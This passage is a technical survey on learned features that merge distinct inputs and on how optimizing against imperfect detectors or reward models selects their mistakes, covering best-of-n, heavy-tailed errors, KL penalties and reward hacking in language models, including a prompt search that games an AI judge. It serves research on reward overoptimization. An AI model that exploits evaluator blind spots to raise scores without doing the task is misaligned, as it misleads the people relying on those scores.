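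These losses accumulate. In a network that passes information only forward, later stages cannot recover a difference that an earlier stage has removed, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

Training determines which differences between inputs the network loses, and much of this loss is useful. Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) studied this loss in *Feature Collapse* using artificial sentences. They divided 1,200 words equally among three concepts: vegetable, dairy and meat. Each of 1,000 categories was a sequence of 15 concepts, and each sentence in a category replaced every concept with a random word from that concept. The network was trained on only five sentences per category, so it could not rely on the same words recurring in the same places.

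When all words were equally common, the network gave nearly identical features to all the words in a concept and classified every test sentence correctly. Laurent and colleagues then made a few words common and most rare, as in real text. Rare words got smaller features than common ones, and accuracy fell to 45%. Adding a step that rescales each word's features to a standard mean and spread made the features within each concept nearly identical again, and accuracy returned to 100%. The network also reached 100% without this step when it had 500 training sentences per category, so nearly identical features were not necessary, but the network needed much less training data with them.

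The network could handle new sentences because it treated "cheese" and "yogurt" as the same thing. But those features are useless to somebody who wants cheese and will not accept yogurt. An encoder that discards nothing is easy to build, since it can copy its input, but then g has to learn everything from scratch. The realistic aim is an encoder that merges states only when they agree on the intended property, though such an encoder is hard to learn from limited training cases.

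### Pictures with the wrong content and the same scores

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that let them see exactly what the class scores left out. Their network turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can also turn the list back into the image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the numbers serve as class scores, and the classifier doesn't use the rest.

They combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. On handwritten digits, they could turn virtually any digit into any other without changing the scores. The classifier's accuracy was comparable to that of standard networks, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, against 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet50. They found the same failure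 in ResNet152, which cannot run backwards, by using gradient descent to match the scores approximately.

The invertible network still contained the missing information. A new classifier that used only the numbers the original one had ignored did even better. A better read-out could therefore help if φ returns the whole list of numbers, but not if it returns only the class scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards class scores that predict the label. Once the network can predict the label perfectly from one clue, minimizing the loss does little to make it use others. They tested this by adding to each training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training data, but when they removed the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of test digits. In a second version, background textures revealed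 the class during training but were random in the test, and the error rate was 87.8%.

They then added a penalty for leaving information about the class in the unused numbers. In the invertible network, this reduced the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. Changing the unused numbers now altered the style of the original digits but not which digits they were. But the penalty helps only with differences that the labels mark, so it would not help with a glass replica that never appeared in training.

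### Matching the features of another image

Collisions can be constructed in ordinary networks too, at any layer. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour and colleagues started from a source image and changed it slightly until its internal features resembled those of a guide image from another class. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the problem as finding the image I that minimizes

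‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_guide)‖², with no pixel further than δ from I_source,

where φₖ is the network up to layer k. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they also converted the resulting features back into pictures, and these pictures resembled the guide image.

Gradient ascent on a single feature causes errors in the read-outs that depend on that feature. Matching all of a layer's features causes errors in nearly any smooth read-out of that layer, including one trained later as a safeguard. For example, if an empty room has the same features as a room with a diamond, a second detector built on those features will probably report a diamond too.

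Feather and colleagues started from random noise instead of requiring the image to stay close to a source. They adjusted the noise until its activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural image. They call the result a model metamer, after metamers, physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They counted a match only if the activations were far closer than those of random pairs of images and the network put the metamer and the natural image in the same class.

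People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard vision networks, people recognized fewer metamers from later stages and were near chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still recognized these metamers as well as the originals. Results were similar for two speech networks, where listeners had to pick the word from 793 options. Four networks trained without labels also produced unrecognizable metamers at late stages, so training with labels is not the only cause.

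Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable, while training on random changes of the same size did not. But even the improved metamers were harder to recognize than natural images. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness to small changes correlated only weakly with how recognizable the metamers were (0.31, not statistically significant). A designer therefore cannot use a good robustness score as evidence that an encoder has few collisions.

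Many of the lost distinctions are specific to one network. People recognized a network's metamers better when other networks recognized them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) built on this finding by generating images to match late-stage features in several networks, switching between the networks every few steps. With a suitable procedure, the images looked natural and people could recognize them. This suggests that a goal feature built on several encoders would have fewer collisions, since two states would have to collide in all of them. Collisions shared by all the encoders would remain.

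### Near collisions in ordinary photographs and sentences

Metamers are synthetic, and most do not look like anything a camera would record. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) instead searched existing photographs for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, clearly separates (below 0.6). The researchers used these pairs to write 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly.

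The differences fell into nine types, including direction, number, viewpoint and the presence of a particular detail. Larger CLIP-style models improved clearly on only two, color and the condition of an object. On a related test of matching pictures to captions, the original CLIP got both pictures right in 19.3% of pairs. The largest model, with about 5 billion parameters, got both right in 33.3%, and the best model, with about a fifth as many parameters, did so in 39.3%. These results don't measure how common such pairs are, because the search selected pairs that CLIP confuses.

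LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two language models that received images through CLIP, tended to fail on the same types of difference as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. This would be expected if the encoder is the bottleneck, since a language model is a far more powerful read-out than a simple score. Consistent with this, *un²CLIP* (2025) reports better average results on these pairs after fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder to capture more visual detail.

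Text encoders have a similar weakness with negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar features, and attributes this to encoders learning what words mean from the words around them, which are much the same in both sentences. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that two models that match text to sound placed a negated description at least as close to its affirmative counterpart as to a paraphrase with the same meaning.

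However, high similarity does not prove that the information is lost. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched "no X" for various objects X. A photograph without the object outranked one with it only 11.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned for negation or word order scored between 9.3% and 19.0%. When the researchers instead used CLIP to estimate the probability p that X was present and ranked photographs by 1 − p, the result rose to 88.7%.

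This repair shows that the image features do distinguish photographs with X from those without it. It is weaker evidence about the text features, because the researchers' procedure supplied the "no" itself. A better test of the text features was to amplify the part of them that the object names do not account for. This raised the result for negation from 12% to about 66%, so some information about the "no" had survived. For "neither A nor B", the same part pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it did not help. A designer who suspects a collision should therefore train a new read-out on the disputed cases before concluding that the encoder is at fault.

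### Why language models rarely have exact collisions

The argument from dimensions does not apply to text, because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and even a single real number could in principle take a different value for each. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models almost surely give any two different prompts different features.

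For two given prompts, the squared distance between their features is a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different features. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one. Gradient descent does not lead into this set either, because its steps cannot map a region with volume onto a set without any.

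They also compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions. In a further test, they added every possible next token to ten prompts whose features were unusually close, and found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

The theorem is about texts, but a goal is usually about what the texts describe. If a true report and a false one use the same words, they are the same prompt, so they produce the same features. Different features can also be too close for a practical read-out to separate. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured how far the features of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models move per changed token, in the pairs of prompts where they move least. This distance tended to shrink as prompts got longer. Rounding the features to 8 bits produced no exact collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits produced some, mostly in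 deep layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the features, so the features could still take many more values.

### What collisions cost a search

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best input when each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next test. With complicated inputs, the model often works on learned features. In this setting, Zhang, Nord and Chen (2022), in *Learning Representation for Bayesian Optimization with Collision-free Regularization*, define a collision as two inputs with the same features but different true values. To include near collisions, they penalize each pair of inputs by

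max(λ|y₁ − y₂| − |z₁ − z₂|, 0),

where y₁ and y₂ are the measured values, z₁ and z₂ are the features, and λ sets how much separation a difference in value requires. With λ = 1, values of 5 and 1 and features 0.5 apart, the penalty is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Inputs with similar values incur little or no penalty, however close their features are, and Zhang and colleagues regard merging them as desirable.

The statistical model treats a collision as noise because the same point seems to give different results. In one example based on a physics formula, the search without the penalty chose its next test to resolve the uncertainty around the best result so far, while the search with the penalty moved toward the true optimum. Across six tasks, including two from cosmology, searches with the penalty matched or beat the best competing method. Giving more weight to pairs with high values sometimes improved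 the search further.

Ordinary measures of fit did not reveal the collisions. On one test function, the model without the penalty had more collisions than the model with it, but their errors were similar. Larger networks often had just as many collisions.

These searches could discover their collisions because every test returned the true value. An agent that pursues a learned goal feature gets only g(φ(o(s))), which is the same for both states in an exact collision, so it sees no noise that could reveal the error.

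### Collisions that exist but are hard to find

Cryptographers rely on functions that must have collisions but for which nobody can find one in a reasonable time. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* whether a neural network can be such a function. They study one layer with random weights, n inputs and m outputs, all of them +1 or −1. If n is 100 and m is 90, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible input vectors and 2⁹⁰ possible output vectors, so on average about a thousand input vectors lead to each output vector.

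If each unit outputs only the sign of its weighted sum and m is small enough compared with n, collisions are easy to find. An algorithm can choose two quite different inputs that make every sum positive, so every unit outputs +1 for both. The same method works for any unit whose output stays constant once the sum exceeds a fairly low threshold.

Benedetti and colleagues made the task hard by letting each unit's output flip back and forth at many random points over a wide range of sums. They proved that, with such units, any algorithm that fixes the inputs one at a time and never revises them has an exponentially small chance of success. The proof covers only pairs that differ in a sizable fraction of their inputs, and it does not rule out other types of algorithm.

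This offers little protection for current encoders, whose units do not oscillate in this way. Gradient descent found close matches in all the networks that Feather and colleagues tested. Cryptographers distinguish between finding any colliding pair and finding a partner for a given input, which can be much harder. An agent with a goal feature does not have to do either, because it needs only an input that falsely activates the goal feature. That input's features need not match those of any real success.

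## Why searching for high scores selects the detector's mistakes

A search can end at a false activation even though nobody was looking for one. Any procedure that generates candidates and keeps the highest scorer will keep a false activation over any real success that scores lower. The result therefore depends on the detector's accuracy at the very top of its range, where ordinary test data contain almost no examples.

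### Best of n with one rare mistake

The simplest search is best-of-n, which generates n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it with language models by generating several answers and returning the one a reward model scores highest.

Suppose each candidate has a true value, a measure of how well it achieves what the designers want. For ordinary candidates, the score equals the true value, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). One candidate in 10,000 is a false activation with a score of 6 and a true value of 0. This detector is exactly right about 99.99% of candidates, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.998.

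If the n candidates include no false activation, the search returns the best ordinary one. If they include at least one, it almost certainly returns a false activation, because only about one ordinary candidate in a billion scores above 6. The expected true value is therefore about

0.9999ⁿ × mₙ,

where 0.9999ⁿ is the chance of having no false activation among the n candidates, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

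| n | Chance of no false activation | mₙ | Expected true value | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 3.24 | 2.93 | 3.50 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 3.85 | 1.42 | 5.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 4.38 | 0.0002 | 6.00 |

The expected true value peaks a little below n = 1,000 and then falls sharply, while the score keeps rising. The best ordinary candidate improves slowly with more sampling. Its expected score, mₙ, never exceeds √(2 ln n), a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates adds only 0.6 to mₙ, but it raises the chance of including a false activation from about 10% to 63%.

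Sorting candidates by score shows the same effect. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 13.5 ordinary ones score above 3, 0.3 above 4 and 0.003 above 5, while one false activation scores above all three thresholds. False activations therefore make up about 7% of candidates scoring above 3, 76% of those above 4 and 99.7% of those above 5.

Making false activations rarer helps less than one might expect. If only one candidate in a million were a false activation, the best n would be around 50,000, but the expected true value there would be only about 4.0, compared with 2.9 before. The damage also depends on the true value of the false activations. If it were −10 instead of 0, then at the original rate the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates would have an expected true value of −4.9, much worse than a random pick.

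*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a similar case in which the scores are noisy. A safety filter accepts a safe class that makes up 39% of all candidates and an unsafe class that makes up 1%. The learned reward sometimes greatly overestimates the unsafe class. The search returns an unsafe candidate 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. The average true reward falls from about 0.786 to 0.200.

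### When every score is slightly wrong

Most detectors are a little wrong about everything, so a more general model is

score = value + error.

If value and error are independent and normal with mean 0, a candidate with score u has an expected value of

u × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

Suppose value has a standard deviation of 1 and error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The factor is then 1/1.25 = 0.8, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected value of 3.2. The score is higher than the expected value, but selecting for high scores still helps. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected value of 2.9, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 has an expected value of 3.9.

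By the usual measures, this second detector is much worse than the one with rare mistakes. Its mean squared error is 0.25, about 70 times the other detector's 0.0036, and its correlation with true value is 0.89 instead of 0.998. But at n = 1,000 the two do about equally well, and at n = 100,000 the detector with rare mistakes is useless. A designer who compares detectors by average accuracy could easily choose the wrong one for a large search. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking how well the ranking by score matches true utility within a pool of candidates. This check requires labeled outcomes.

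Independence is a strong assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it for normal distributions in which value varies more than error. If c is the covariance between value and error, the factor becomes

(Var(value) + c) / (Var(value) + Var(error) + 2c).

In the example above, a covariance of 0.25 lowers the factor from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1. Selection still increases value without limit. But as the threshold rises, the correlation between score and value among the candidates that pass it tends to zero, so the score becomes less useful for picking the best of them.

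Things can go wrong with normal distributions if bad candidates have more variable scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. With many candidates, the spread of the scores matters more than their averages. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

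n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong.

For example, if correct answers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, then n* = e⁸, or about 3,000. The formula is only approximate, in part because it ignores how common correct answers are. When Yano and colleagues scored answers to mathematics and programming problems with several reward models, correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. A reward model can therefore do well on pairwise comparisons, which are commonly used to train and test such models, and still fail in a large search.

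### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that e^(kx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every k > 0. For example, a distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

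Suppose that errors follow this second distribution and that a search keeps only candidates scoring above 100. A candidate with a value of 0 needs an error above 100 to pass, and one with a value of 4 needs an error above 96, which is only (100/96)³ = 1.13 times as likely. If value is standard normal, a value of 4 is about 3,000 times rarer than a value of 0, so the threshold hardly changes the mix of values. If errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1 and the threshold were 10, a candidate with a value of 4 would be about 10¹⁴ times as likely to pass as one with a value of 0.

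Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. Let V be the true value and X the error, and suppose that

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, which implies that a large sum of two errors is nearly always due to one huge error;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

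Then the expected value of V, given that V + X ≥ t, tends to the ordinary mean of V as t grows, so in the limit choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. Conversely, they prove that if the error is independent of value and has a tail that falls off fast enough, and value has no upper bound, then expected value goes to infinity as t grows.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that a search will do well at practical scales. In the best-of-n example, no score is too high by more than 6, so the errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed, though they are not independent of value. True value does eventually recover, because among 10 billion candidates at least one ordinary candidate would almost certainly score above 6. But the search does badly between a few thousand candidates and about a billion, and a larger search may be impractical.

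Independence also matters in the limit. Kwa and colleagues give an example where value is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when value lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, but extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, those between −1 and 1, because a large error is far more common than a large value. They say that the expected value tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, since candidates near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold, but their point stands because even very strong selection doesn't produce excellent candidates.

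Selection can also be harmful when error and value are dependent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish between over-optimizing a measure being useless for the true goal and being harmful to it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which value is never negative and averages 1, and low-value candidates tend to have large errors. With one choice of parameters, candidates scoring above a high threshold m have an expected value of about 1/m², or 0.01 at m = 10. In this family of examples, expected value falls faster as the threshold rises if the error tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone does not determine the damage.

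### What this implies for a KL penalty

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training maximizes

E[reward] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the original one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each output. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The hope is that a policy close to the original one stays where the reward model is accurate.

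The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that closeness in this sense can be worth very little. For any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) < ε. The proof takes the part of Q above some large t and raises its total probability to c/t. These outcomes are each worth more than t, so they add at least c to the mean. The cost is roughly

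(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / Q(X > t) ),

which goes to zero as t grows, because in a heavy-tailed distribution even extreme outcomes are not very rare.

For example, suppose that under the original policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and that c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy produces rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces rewards above 1,000,000 in one case in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. Both changes add at least 10 to the average reward. With a normal tail, the divergence would instead grow with t, at roughly 5t nats.

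A further theorem extends this result to language models, assuming that each step appends the chosen token to the text and that reward depends only on the finished text. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If true utility is light-tailed, it must return to the original model's level as the divergence goes to zero, however high the reward. A high reward with a low KL divergence is therefore not evidence of a good model. No positive weight β on the KL penalty solves the problem, because the penalized objective has no upper limit.

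These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence, and that true utility might then grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, where making rare exploits more extreme may raise reward more than improving ordinary answers. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent, utility can grow without limit as the penalty weakens.

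The available measurements suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored random token sequences and text from a chat model with two open reward models. Most distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. But nobody can search all possible sequences, and experiments have found that true quality falls under optimization anyway. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in those experiments depended on true utility.

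Some other measures of divergence, such as Rényi divergence, penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example above, moving from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the Rényi divergence of order 2 from about 11.5 to 18.4. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise. This limit doesn't guarantee that the remaining increase reflects real quality.

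If all errors lie in an interval of width M, KL divergence limits the change in average error to at most M√(KL/2), as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In the best-of-n example, M is 6, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 0.6. Even a perfect detector could raise average value by only about 0.2 at that divergence, so the bound cannot show that optimization helped.

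### What low test error guarantees

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies how a reward model's test error relates to regret, which is how much true reward an agent loses by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. The paper proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret if the test data cover every possible situation and action. But for any error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still lead to high regret.

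The two results are compatible because the error that counts as "sufficiently low" depends on the data. In the simplest case, an agent chooses one option from a list, each option makes up at least a fraction d of the test data, and the average absolute error is ε. The total error on any two options is at most ε/d, since a larger total would push the average above ε. If the agent picks the option with the highest learned reward, its regret is at most the combined error on that option and the best one, which is at most ε/d.

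With 10,000 equally common options, one of which scores 6 too high, the average error is only 0.0006. But d is 0.0001, so the guarantee still allows a regret of up to 6. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. A language model has far more than 10,000 possible answers, most of which never appear in any test set, so no achievable test error gives a useful guarantee of this type.

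Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalizes distance from a reference policy. Their negative result concerns the worst reward model consistent with a given test error. A real reward model's mistakes may fall where they do no harm, but a low test error is not evidence that they do.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

These are all examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds.

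Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for noise. The case with independent normal errors is a pure example. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, by using Bayesian statistics. Both views are reasonable, because multiplying every score by 0.8 removes the exaggeration in the example but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search picks the same candidate. The correction can improve the choice only if some scores are known to be noisier than others.

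Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The best-of-n example fits this description because the score is a very good guide below 3 and a very poor one above 5. Unlike in the usual picture, the false activations here come from the same source as the ordinary candidates, so the search can find them by going far enough into the tail without leaving the distribution.

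In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favor long answers, because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative. The fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with its own goals. The same paper says that its models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies, and that the patterns it measured may break down for models that are.

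The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" may not belong under Goodhart's law. For a goal feature, the practical difference is that independent normal errors reduce the benefit of further optimization but never reverse it, while the other kinds can make further optimization harmful.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

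*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers the Proxy Compression Hypothesis as an explanation for why these failures are common in large models. It attributes them to three forces. First, evaluators compress complicated human objectives into simple scores, so different behaviors receive the same score, much as colliding states receive the same features. Second, optimization pushes the model toward whatever scores highly. Third, models and evaluators adapt to each other during training, which often preserves their blind spots.

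Compressing value into a single number is neither sufficient nor necessary for such failures. Wahi points out that a single number can rank outcomes perfectly for a particular task. In the best-of-n example, true value is already a single number, and the failure comes entirely from scoring one type of candidate wrongly. The evaluator also doesn't need to adapt, because a fixed detector and a large enough search produce the whole effect.

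The hypothesis also assumes that exploiting a blind spot is easier than doing the task. This is probably the most important assumption, because when both behaviors score the same, an optimizer will favor the bad one only if it is easier to find. In the example, a false activation with a score of 6 turns up once in 10,000 candidates and a genuine 6 about once in a billion, so the mistake is about 100,000 times easier to find. Whether real tasks have a similar imbalance has to be measured task by task, but it probably occurs mostly where genuine success is hard.

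### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a stronger claim. They ask how much information designers must supply before a fixed objective is safe to give to an agent that optimizes it fully. Their theorem says that for the agent to achieve at least an acceptable value V†, the proxy objective must contain at least

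(1/p) × D(V†, b)

bits of information about the true one. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, and b is roughly the value that results from optimizing an arbitrary objective. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and b.

If V† = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If any given outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of human judgments, but much less data than developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. For D to be terabytes, b would have to be extraordinarily close to zero.

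The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the others. Learned detectors are useful because this assumption is false. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and replaces p with the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could still be tiny. However, if a group is as broad as "the power grid keeps running", a capable agent could reach it in nearly every environment, and the factor 1/p would be close to 1. The result depends heavily on how well judgments about familiar outcomes generalize to the strange ones that a powerful optimizer might produce.

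They also assume an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for an objective that never changes. When they relax the assumption of full optimization, they show that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some limited level of optimization does better than an uninformed policy, however little information the designers can supply. This matches the peak near n = 1,000 in the best-of-n example. But the theorem gives no way to find the right level, which in the example depends on how often false activations occur, and the designers would not know that.

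### How the choice of optimizer matters

Two optimizers can use the same detector and move equally far from the original distribution, yet get very different results. The ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(λ × score), with λ = 1/β, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the best-of-n example, ordinary candidates have an average value of λ and a total weight before rescaling of about e^(λ²/2), while false activations have a total weight of 0.0001 × e^(6λ).

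With λ = 2, these weights are 7.4 and 16.3, so false activations make up 69% of the output and the expected true value is 0.62. The KL divergence is about 6.3 nats. Best-of-n has about the same divergence at n = 1,500, but its expected true value there is 2.9. As λ rises from 0, the expected true value peaks at about 1.2, near λ = 1.4, and then falls almost to zero. It recovers only as λ approaches 10, where the weighting favors ordinary candidates that score around 10. Those candidates are far too rare to find by sampling.

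The penalized optimum gets the highest possible average score for its divergence, about 4.8 here compared with 3.7 for best-of-n, by giving more weight to the false activations. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it would make the same selections if the false activations scored 60 instead of 6. Exponential weighting also depends on the size of the scores, and a score of 60 would dominate even at a small λ. Zhang, Li and colleagues find a similar difference in theory, with best-of-n remaining controlled for heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit fails.

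Optimizers also differ in which mistakes they can find. Best-of-n can return only what the generator produces. To have a good chance of finding a mistake that makes up a fraction q of candidates, it needs about 1/q samples, so finding a one-in-a-trillion mistake would take about a trillion samples, more than nearly anyone can generate.

Gradient search can find inputs that no realistic generator would ever produce, like the unrecognizable images that AlexNet classified with near certainty. The best token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found with a gradient-guided search had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the chat model. Its reward was only about 2 points above average, so rarity alone does not make an input a serious mistake. Gradient search also needs access to the detector's gradients, it can get stuck, and nothing ensures that the input it finds corresponds to an achievable state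 of the world. An agent that plans in a learned feature space can likewise aim for features that match no achievable state, which can make it fail on problems it had already solved.

Policy training begins with samples, like best-of-n, but each update makes high-scoring behavior more common in later samples. Training can therefore find very rare mistakes, provided that each step toward them raises the score. Suppose a mistake requires four unusual choices, each with a probability of one in 1,000. Independent sampling would find all four together once in a trillion attempts. If each choice raises the score a little by itself, training can learn them one at a time, with perhaps a few thousand samples for each. If only the complete combination scores well, training is unlikely to find it either.

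Changing a model's prompt can also exploit a detector, even if the model's weights stay the same. Wahi reports that an automated search over prompts raised the share of answers whose rationales passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

No optimizer is safest against every detector, because the outputs a detector misjudges can also be common. In an example Wahi works through with five possible outputs, the original model produces a worthless output half the time, and the detector gives that output the highest score. Best-of-n and exponential weighting both do worse than the original model as optimization increases. So does a more restricted method that stands in for prompt changes, whose true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Keeping the optimized policy close to the original gives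 little protection here, because the original already produces the worthless output so often.

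## What happens when language models are trained against learned reward models

Developers of language models routinely optimize against learned reward models. Researchers can therefore study the kinds of detector that developers use in practice and measure how real quality changes as the learned score rises.

### How a reward model works

A language model turns a text into a list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To make a reward model, developers remove the part that predicts tokens and attach a single output in its place. The rest of the network is the encoder φ, and the new output is the read-out g. In the simplest design, g is a weighted sum of the features at the end of the text, so the score of answer y to prompt x is

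r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

where w is a list of learned weights.

The training data are comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the difference between two scores into the probability of that choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 5 points gives 99.3%. Training adjusts φ and w to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

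Only differences between scores affect this fit. Adding 10 points to every answer's score would change no prediction, so a score of 17 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers. If the training comparisons included nothing similar to a particular text, its score is an extrapolation. This is one reason accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a reliable training target, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

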